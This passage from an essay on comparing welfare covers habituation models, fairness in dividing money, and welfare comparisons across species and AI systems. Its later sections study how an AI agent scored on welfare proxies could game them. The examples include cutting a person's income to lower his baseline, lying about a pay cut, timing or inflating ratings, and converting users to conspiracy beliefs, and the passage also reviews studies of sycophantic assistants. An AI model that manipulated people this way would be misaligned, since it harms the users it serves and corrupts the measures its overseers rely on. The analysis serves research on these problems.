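| Range of feeling | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 |
| Feeling now | −4 | −3 |
| Zero-one score now | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Relief from the dose | 3 | 2 |
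| Rise in zero-one score | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Mia is in more pain than Leo, and the dose would relieve more pain for her than for him. Under the zero-one rule, though, Leo counts as worse off and as gaining more, so he gets the dose.

A real helper would not know their ranges. Without evidence about who can feel more, it is reasonable to guess that the ranges are equal, because any other assumption would favour one of them for no reason. The rule works better as a guess than as a definition of who is worse off.

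Knowing the true ranges might not make the division fairer either. Suppose Leo gets half as much utility as Mia from any income, and both have logarithmic utility. The division with the largest total utility gives Leo half as much money as Mia. In 1973 Sen described a similar case, in which a disabled man got less utility from his income than another person did. He objected that the disabled man would lose twice, because he gets less utility from the same income and would also receive less income.

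### A small sum for Ana or Ben

Suppose that Ana and Ben differ only in their pasts, so the same formula with the same a applies to both. In the ratio model, they have the same marginal utility, 1/60 (0.017) for each extra thousand, so a helper who wants to do the most good has no reason to choose one over the other. In the subtractive model, marginal utility is 1/(c − a r). With a = 0.25, this is 0.019 for Ana and 0.033 for Ben, so the helper would do more good by giving the money to Ben.

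Carla earns 40,000 and used to earn 30,000, so her marginal utility in the subtractive model is 1/32.5, or 0.031. Ben would get the money before her too, even though he earns 50% more than she does.

His priority over her doesn't last. The table shows marginal utilities in the subtractive model if baselines close half the remaining gap each year, as in the earlier examples.

| Years since the change in income | Ana | Ben | Carla |
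|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Once fully used to it | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.033 |

Carla is ahead of Ben after one year, and she would be ahead after two years even if baselines closed only a tenth of the gap each year. Ben's lead over Ana also shrinks to zero. If the helper can offer a yearly payment for life instead of a single sum, Carla has the strongest claim in the long run. People get used to the payment too, so each extra thousand a year is then worth 1/c, which is 0.025 for Carla and 0.017 for Ana and Ben.

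The subtractive model therefore supports short-term help for people whose income has just fallen, but not lasting support for people who used to be rich. Unemployment insurance in many countries works roughly this way, paying a share of past earnings for a limited time.

A helper who can't tell which model is right loses nothing by choosing Ben over Ana, since he gains as much as she does in one model and more in the other. Choosing him over Carla is riskier, because he would gain 0.003 more than she would if the subtractive model is right, but 0.008 less if the ratio model is. If we treat the two models' units as the same, the helper should be at least 76% confident in the subtractive model before giving the money to Ben instead of Carla.

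### Should Ben's old salary count?

Many people will feel that having been rich doesn't entitle Ben to extra money, even if he would enjoy it more. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem in 1981 for the view that everyone should have equal welfare. He imagined a man called Louis who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste. If Louis comes to need fine wine to be as satisfied as others are with beer, a society that equalised welfare would have to buy him wine at their expense. Dworkin argued that people should instead have equal shares of resources and pay for their own tastes. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treated more like handicaps.

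Ben differs from Louis in that he chose a well-paid job but didn't set out to get used to the salary. By Dworkin's test, it matters whether Ben is glad to have high standards or would get rid of them if he could. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that responsibility should depend more on whether people could have avoided acquiring their tastes. That would count against someone who spent lavishly for years knowing he would get used to it, but not against a child whose rich parents lost everything. The objection is also practical, because people would have less reason to save in good years if being used to luxury entitled them to more help.

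Giving priority to the worse off can favour Ben. In the ratio model with a = 0.6, he is the worst off of the three, with a utility of 1.22 compared with 1.65 for Carla and 2.05 for Ana. A helper who gives priority to people with low experienced utility would choose him over Ana, even though both would gain the same amount. The helper would also choose him over Carla if a gain at his level counted more than 1.5 times as much as a gain at hers.

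The answer changes if priority depends on people's whole lives. When Ana and Ben were fully used to their old salaries, Ben's utility was 0.55 a year higher than Ana's. Ana's is now 0.83 a year higher than Ben's, but this difference halves every year, so it will total only 1.66. Three years on their old salaries were enough to give Ben about the same total lead.

People who measure advantage by resources see no difference between Ana and Ben, unless Ben has savings left from his better years, and they put Carla first. Sen looks instead at capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, such as eating well, seeing a doctor or taking part in community life. If Ben can't afford to visit his daughter because of a mortgage he took out on his old salary, that could count in his favour. Neither measure counts his disappointment on payday, so both leave out some real unhappiness.

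In *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism*, Quiggin uses the same utility function for everyone. He treats utility as a construct for comparing ways of dividing resources, "not a number in people's heads". He dismisses "utility monsters", Nozick's imaginary beings who get so much out of resources that a utilitarian would have to give them everything. He thinks we have to judge how much more an extra dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one, and that a logarithmic utility function is a good answer.

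Quiggin applies this to Elon Musk, whose wealth he puts at about 10¹¹ dollars. With logarithms to base 10, that wealth contributes 11 to total utility. Cutting it to a million dollars would reduce the contribution to 6. Raising the incomes of 5,000 workers by about 0.2% would make up for the loss, if we ignore any effect of Musk's wealth on other people.

With this function, Ana and Ben have equal claims and Carla comes first. The ratio model gives the same result when the aim is the largest total gain, so someone who accepts that model can use Quiggin's function to divide small sums without knowing anybody's past. A shared function is also practical for public policy, because a tax office that adjusted for baselines would have to find out what everyone was used to, and people would have a reason to exaggerate. But a shared function ignores differences that matter, such as the cost of a disability,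 unless someone adjusts the incomes first. A friend with 1,000 to give away has less reason than a tax office to ignore what Ben is going through.

### Other species and artificial minds

Harsanyi's assumption becomes harder to defend as the beings compared become less alike. Fischer and Sebo (2023) test the equal-range rule on an elephant and an ant in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*. Suppose the elephant's welfare can run from −0.9 to 0.9 and the ant's only from −0.009 to 0.009. If the elephant is 10% as badly off as it can be, its welfare is −0.09. If the ant is 50% as badly off as it can be, its welfare is −0.0045. The elephant is worse off, but if we gave both animals the same range, we would conclude that the ant was.

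These ranges are invented, but the conclusion would hold unless the ant's range were at least twenty times as wide. To estimate real ranges, researchers need to rely on something observable, such as how much information an animal's brain can process. Fischer and Sebo argue that such estimates make sense only if the animals' feelings have broadly similar structures, functions and origins. Evolution gives some reason to think this is true of elephants and ants.

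That reason may not apply to an AI system. If such a system has feelings at all, they may differ from ours in origin and structure, and a given amount of processing might not correspond to the same intensity of feeling. Its feelings could even be of a kind that we can't compare with ours. Unlike an ant, though, an AI system might be able to describe its experiences. Fischer and Sebo think it reasonable to distrust such reports for now, but expect that better methods for checking AI systems could eventually justify giving the reports some weight.

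## Artificial agents that act on estimated welfare

An observer that only estimates Ben's welfare can be wrong without affecting him. But an artificial agent that also acts, and whose designers judge it by its own estimates of his welfare, can raise those estimates without making him better off.

Suppose a company builds a program to look after Ben and scores it by the satisfaction rating he gives every Friday. The program could raise the rating by finding him a cheaper flat. It could also alter the proxy by asking for the rating just after he has spoken to his daughter, or alter the scale by showing him stories about people in desperate trouble until he gives an 8 to a feeling he used to call a 6. It could even alter his baseline by getting him used to less. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a program that learns by trial and error repeats whatever has raised its score.

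The baseline is a special case because, if the ratio model is right, Ben actually feels better when he is used to less. A hedonist would have to count that as a benefit and weigh it against the hardship that produced it. Someone who doubts that contentment under deprivation is welfare would not count it.

### Cutting an income and restoring it

In this example, the ratio model has a = 1 and the baseline is last year's income. Ben is fully used to an income of 60,000. An agent that controls his income cuts it to 30,000 for a year and then restores it.

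| Year | Income | Baseline | Utility | Utility with losses counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut | 30 | 60 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| Restored | 60 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Total | | | 0 | −0.69 |

If the designers count only the last year, the agent scores 0.69 for causing a year of hardship and 0 for leaving Ben alone. If they add up both years, the cut also scores 0, so the agent has no reason to make it or to avoid it. Counting losses double, as a crude form of loss aversion, gives the agent a reason to avoid the cut, but it also penalises temporary gains. A single year on 120,000 would score 0.69 and the return to 60,000 would score −1.39, so the agent would turn down a free one-year bonus on Ben's behalf.

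Partial habituation changes the total effect of the cut on Ben's welfare. With a = 0.6, he is 0.69 worse off in the first year and 0.42 better off in the second than he would have been without the cut, a net loss of 0.28. An agent judged on the total would leave his income alone, but one judged on his welfare at the end would still cut it.

If baselines are expectations, as Kőszegi and Rabin proposed, the agent could make Ben's current pay count as a gain without changing it. It could tell him that his pay is about to be halved, wait until he believes it, and then say there has been a mistake.

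### Reward functions that a system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of such problems. The world is in a state s, and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a by the system can change both, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can be good under one and bad under another. The designer has to decide which of these rewards to add up.

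In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he believes the theories. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it converts him. Because the two ratings favour different courses of action, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

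They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from the first to the second. If the average reward the system can get after the change is higher than the best it can get without the change, a system that adds up ratings as they come and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve this. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement at once but reduces the user's trust later, so a system avoids it only if it plans far enough ahead to account for that loss.

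Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Pays to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything | Ignores what earlier selves thought of the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early views, and can still change the person |
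| Natural shifts | The judgements the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their views, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how the judgements develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Permits quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
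| Privileged | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every reachable self must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Although people often understand their lives better in retrospect, an agent can increase the final-reward objective by cutting a person's income. Suppose Ben judges each of the past ten years by the baseline he has at the end. If he earns 60,000 every year, the total score is 0. If the agent cuts his income to 30,000 in the tenth year and his baseline falls to match, his income in each of the nine earlier years is now twice what he is used to, and the total rises to 6.24.

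Judging by the initial self's preferences avoids that trick but can also harm people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that acts on his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the later Derek rates every step at −10.

The cut-and-restore case is one of the easier ones. A baseline of 60 and a baseline of 30 give different scores to the same income, but both rank more money above less. Two years on 60,000 are better by either baseline than one year on 30,000 and one on 60,000, so the last objective in the table forbids the cut. The objectives work less well when a person's wants change, because the earlier and later selves then disagree about what is better, and the numbers don't show which self to trust. If the man had disliked exercise until he took it up, the same −100 and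 +100 would describe an influence that many people would welcome.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows all the reward functions and how they change. The difficulty would therefore remain even if the system could infer perfectly from Ben's behaviour what he wants now and would want later. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

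### Engagement mistaken for welfare

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or places to show people, and operators often judge these systems by engagement, such as clicks or time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how engagement can mislead even an operator who cares only about users' happiness. They compare the operator to a host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

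Their user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. Suppose Ana opens a video app. Each video is worth v to her deliberate self on average while she is still interested, and her time is worth W per video elsewhere. After each video, her interest continues with probability q. Once it has gone, she would like to stop, but with probability p the latest video tempts her impulsive self into watching another. Her average session length T and her net utility S are

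T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the videos she wants to watch, and the second covers the ones she can't resist. She doesn't open the app if S would be negative. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give the following results.

| Pull of the next video (p) | Average session (videos) | Ana's net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
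| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tests one version of the app after another will see sessions grow steadily until Ana suddenly quits. The version with the longest sessions leaves her no better off than if the app didn't exist. The company could also have reached 7.5 videos per session by making videos that held her interest longer, without any pull on her impulsive self. Her utility would then have been 3.75, but session length alone doesn't distinguish the two versions.

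When more tempting videos are also better, engagement and utility rise together for a while, although the longest sessions still yield zero utility. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore don't treat all engagement as harmful. They do treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a value judgement, and someone who considers idle scrolling a worthwhile pleasure would score the last few videos differently. The model also leaves out habituation, so what Ana watches today doesn't change what she enjoys tomorrow.

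One remedy is to withhold suggestions that the system isn't confident will help. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, tested this on outings, where a bad suggestion means a wasted journey. They simulated 250 travellers in a grid-shaped city for 60 days, trained the recommender on the first 59 days, scored it on the last, and averaged five runs. One rule allowed a suggestion only if the outing was likely enough to be worth the trip, and the other only if the expected regret, meaning the shortfall from the traveller's best option, was small enough.

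| Recommender | Mean utility of an outing | Opportunities without a suggestion | Travellers left worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 100% | |
| Ordinary | 0.089 | 33% | 39.7% |
| Probability of at least 0.6 | 0.231 | 62% | 32.2% |
| Limited regret | 0.242 | 45% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 41% | 27.8% |

The ordinary recommender helped 43.8% of travellers and harmed almost as many. The two cautious rules closed about half the gap between it and a recommender with perfect knowledge, and reduced the share of travellers harmed by about a fifth. Too much caution removed the benefit, and when the required probability reached 0.9, the recommender made no suggestions.

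These thresholds were among the best performers in the same simulation, so gains elsewhere would probably be smaller. Uğurel and Yabe also specified the travellers' true utility. A recommender for real people would have to estimate utility from ratings and visits, and if it could persuade people to give higher ratings, more of its suggestions would pass its own test.

### Approval and well-being among users of chat assistants

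Developers train chat assistants partly on users' approval, which raises the same problem. Assistants that flatter people or agree with them too readily are usually called *sycophantic*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again, although the conversations made them less inclined to act for others' benefit.

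*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in real use. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make their value judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what happened next. In some conversations, though, users later said they regretted sending messages the assistant had written for them.

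The best evidence that approval changes with time comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user as a friend would. In their main experiment, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

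At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. People had got used to the relationship-seeking versions and had come to like the cold ones more. They also grew sadder about ending the conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, which left them more interested in future AI companionship. Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want their assistant more but like it less, so a company that used return visits to measure satisfaction would overestimate theirs.

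The warm versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points straight after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank. After a month, Kirk and colleagues detected no effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. They conclude that ratings collected after one conversation overestimate how much people will like a warm manner in the long run. Their model was much smaller than the leading ones, so these effects may differ in size in current assistants.

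It is harder to say whether assistants make people better or worse off overall. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one.

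Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The associations were weak, and only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey. People who see few friends for other reasons may also turn to a companion. Zhang and colleagues also cite several studies in which companions reduced loneliness.

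In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased contact with other people, partly because participants asked friends and colleagues for help instead. It had no clear effect on their emotional state or broader well-being. The loneliness result is only moderately secure because 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and participants knew which group they were in.

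Approval and repeated use are poor proxies for welfare, because both can rise while measured well-being does not change. This evidence does not show that assistants make people miserable.

Assistants may also change the standards people judge by. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, let people choose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and then assigned them a partner at random. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which people with more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with meeting others in person. We can't tell from the ratings whether their standards rose, so that a friend who sometimes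 disagrees now disappoints them, or whether their meetings actually got worse.

### Staying uncertain and asking

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues have proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine treats what the person says and does as evidence about the reward function, and it has a reason to ask the person questions because it is uncertain.

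Suppose a program can accept a job offer for Ben. It estimates a 60% chance that the job would raise his welfare by 10 and a 40% chance that it would lower it by 10. Accepting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the program asks, and Ben knows whether the job would be good for him, he takes it only if it is, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking is still better if the time and trouble of answering lower his welfare by 1.

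If Ben gives the wrong answer one time in three, asking him is worth only 2.7, or 1.7 after subtracting 1 for asking, so the program does better by not consulting him. It also does better by not asking when it is nearly certain of the answer. How much the program defers to Ben therefore depends on how good it thinks his judgement is, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't learn this from his behaviour alone. Constant questions would also be tiresome. Most assistance games give the person a fixed reward function, which leaves out the problem of Derek and his poetry.

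### Keeping options open

In another proposal, the agent tries to preserve or increase what people are able to do, without inferring their goals, and leaves them to decide how to use those abilities. Some computer scientists measure this by "empowerment", which is roughly how many different future situations a person can bring about by their own actions.

Such an agent would never cut Ben's income to restore it later. He can do less on 30,000 than on 60,000, whatever he is used to, so the agent doesn't need the value of *a*. It would also have no incentive to make him easier to please.

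But somebody has to decide which options count. Fifty supermarket discounts open up more situations than one train ticket to his daughter's city, but Ben would rather have the ticket. An agent that weights options by how much he cares about them is estimating utility again. People also close off options on purpose, when they marry, have children or sign a mortgage. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well by refusing any later request for unhealthy food. An agent designed to keep her options open would have to refuse her original request.

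### Several proxies and protected baselines

Designers could score an agent on the average of several proxies, such as ratings, health and time spent with friends. This makes cheating harder but not impossible, because the agent will work on whichever proxy is easiest to raise. If flattery raises Ben's rating by 3 points, lowers his score for time with friends by 1 point and leaves his health score unchanged, the average still goes up.

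In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create, and proposes measuring value on several dimensions with critical thresholds. When one dimension is below its threshold, gains on the others can't make up for a loss on it. If Ben's friendships were already near their threshold, the flattering agent would fail this test. However, somebody must set the thresholds, and one badly measured dimension could stop an agent from doing something useful.

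Developers could also wait for better evidence than a rating at the end of a conversation. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, proposes an optional mode that rewards long-term results such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. This would correct for some of the fading Kirk and colleagues observed. But results a year later have many other causes, and an assistant can reduce regret by persuading people that they chose well. Users would also have to opt in, so those who most enjoy flattery might never try it.

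A more direct approach is to forbid the agent to influence baselines, but taken literally this rule is far too strict. If Ana is used to an income of 30,000, the agent would not be allowed to find her a job that pays 60,000, because the job would raise her baseline. The rule would also forbid teaching and therapy, which are supposed to change people.

A milder rule lets the baseline move but scores the agent against the baseline the person would have had without it. Ben's would have been 60, so cutting his income and then restoring it scores −0.69 and then 0, and the agent no longer gains by doing this. Ana's would have been 30, so the agent scores 0.69 for her new job every year, long after she has got used to it. This rule protects people from manipulation but overstates lasting benefits. It also requires an estimate of how someone would have changed without the agent, which is difficult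 when assistants are part of everyday life.

### Leaving the judgement to people

Sharma and colleagues argue that each person must discover their own values, and that an assistant can disempower users by substituting its judgement for theirs, even when the aim is to help. On this view, Ben's assistant could explain what two jobs would involve, and perhaps how people in similar positions got used to the pay, but would leave him to decide how much money matters compared with seeing his daughter.

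The agent can work out which decisions to refer back to him by checking whether they change when the contested assumption does. If one flat is cheaper, quieter and nearer to his work, the agent can recommend it on almost any view of welfare. If the choice depends on whether momentary feeling or satisfaction with life matters more, the agent should tell him so and let him choose.

Handing the decision back to the person also has drawbacks. Some people come to an assistant because they don't want to decide, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is not always harmful. Earlier conversations may also have shaped the person's preferences. Where a decision affects several people, as when a charity divides its money, somebody must still compare their claims. If nobody else does, the agent's designers will already have settled part of the question.

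A more radical objection is that an agent shouldn't estimate welfare at all, but should do what people ask, within limits set by everyone's rights. Ben has a right to his salary, so nobody may halve it to improve his mood next year, and we don't need a calculation involving *a* to see that. An agent with no welfare score also gains nothing by altering Ben's answers or his baseline. Many useful tools already work this way. A calculator, for example, would be less useful if it considered whether the sum was good for Ben.

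The objection is strong for an assistant that serves one competent adult. Requests still need interpretation, though, and they can conflict. If Alice later tells her assistant to forget the diet and order a burger, it can't obey both that request and her earlier one. Other people or systems can also influence what a person requests, as Shi and colleagues' results suggest, so an agent that earns money from requests has a reason to encourage them. Infants and animals make few requests that an agent could follow. A recommender has to put something at the top of the page before the user asks for anything.

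Rights work better as limits than as complete instructions, since they rule out some actions but leave many others open. A doctor needs a patient's consent to operate, but must also judge whether the operation would help. An agent could likewise use welfare estimates to decide what to offer Ben, while leaving him free to refuse. If an estimate were wrong, he would then usually receive a bad suggestion rather than lose a year's income.
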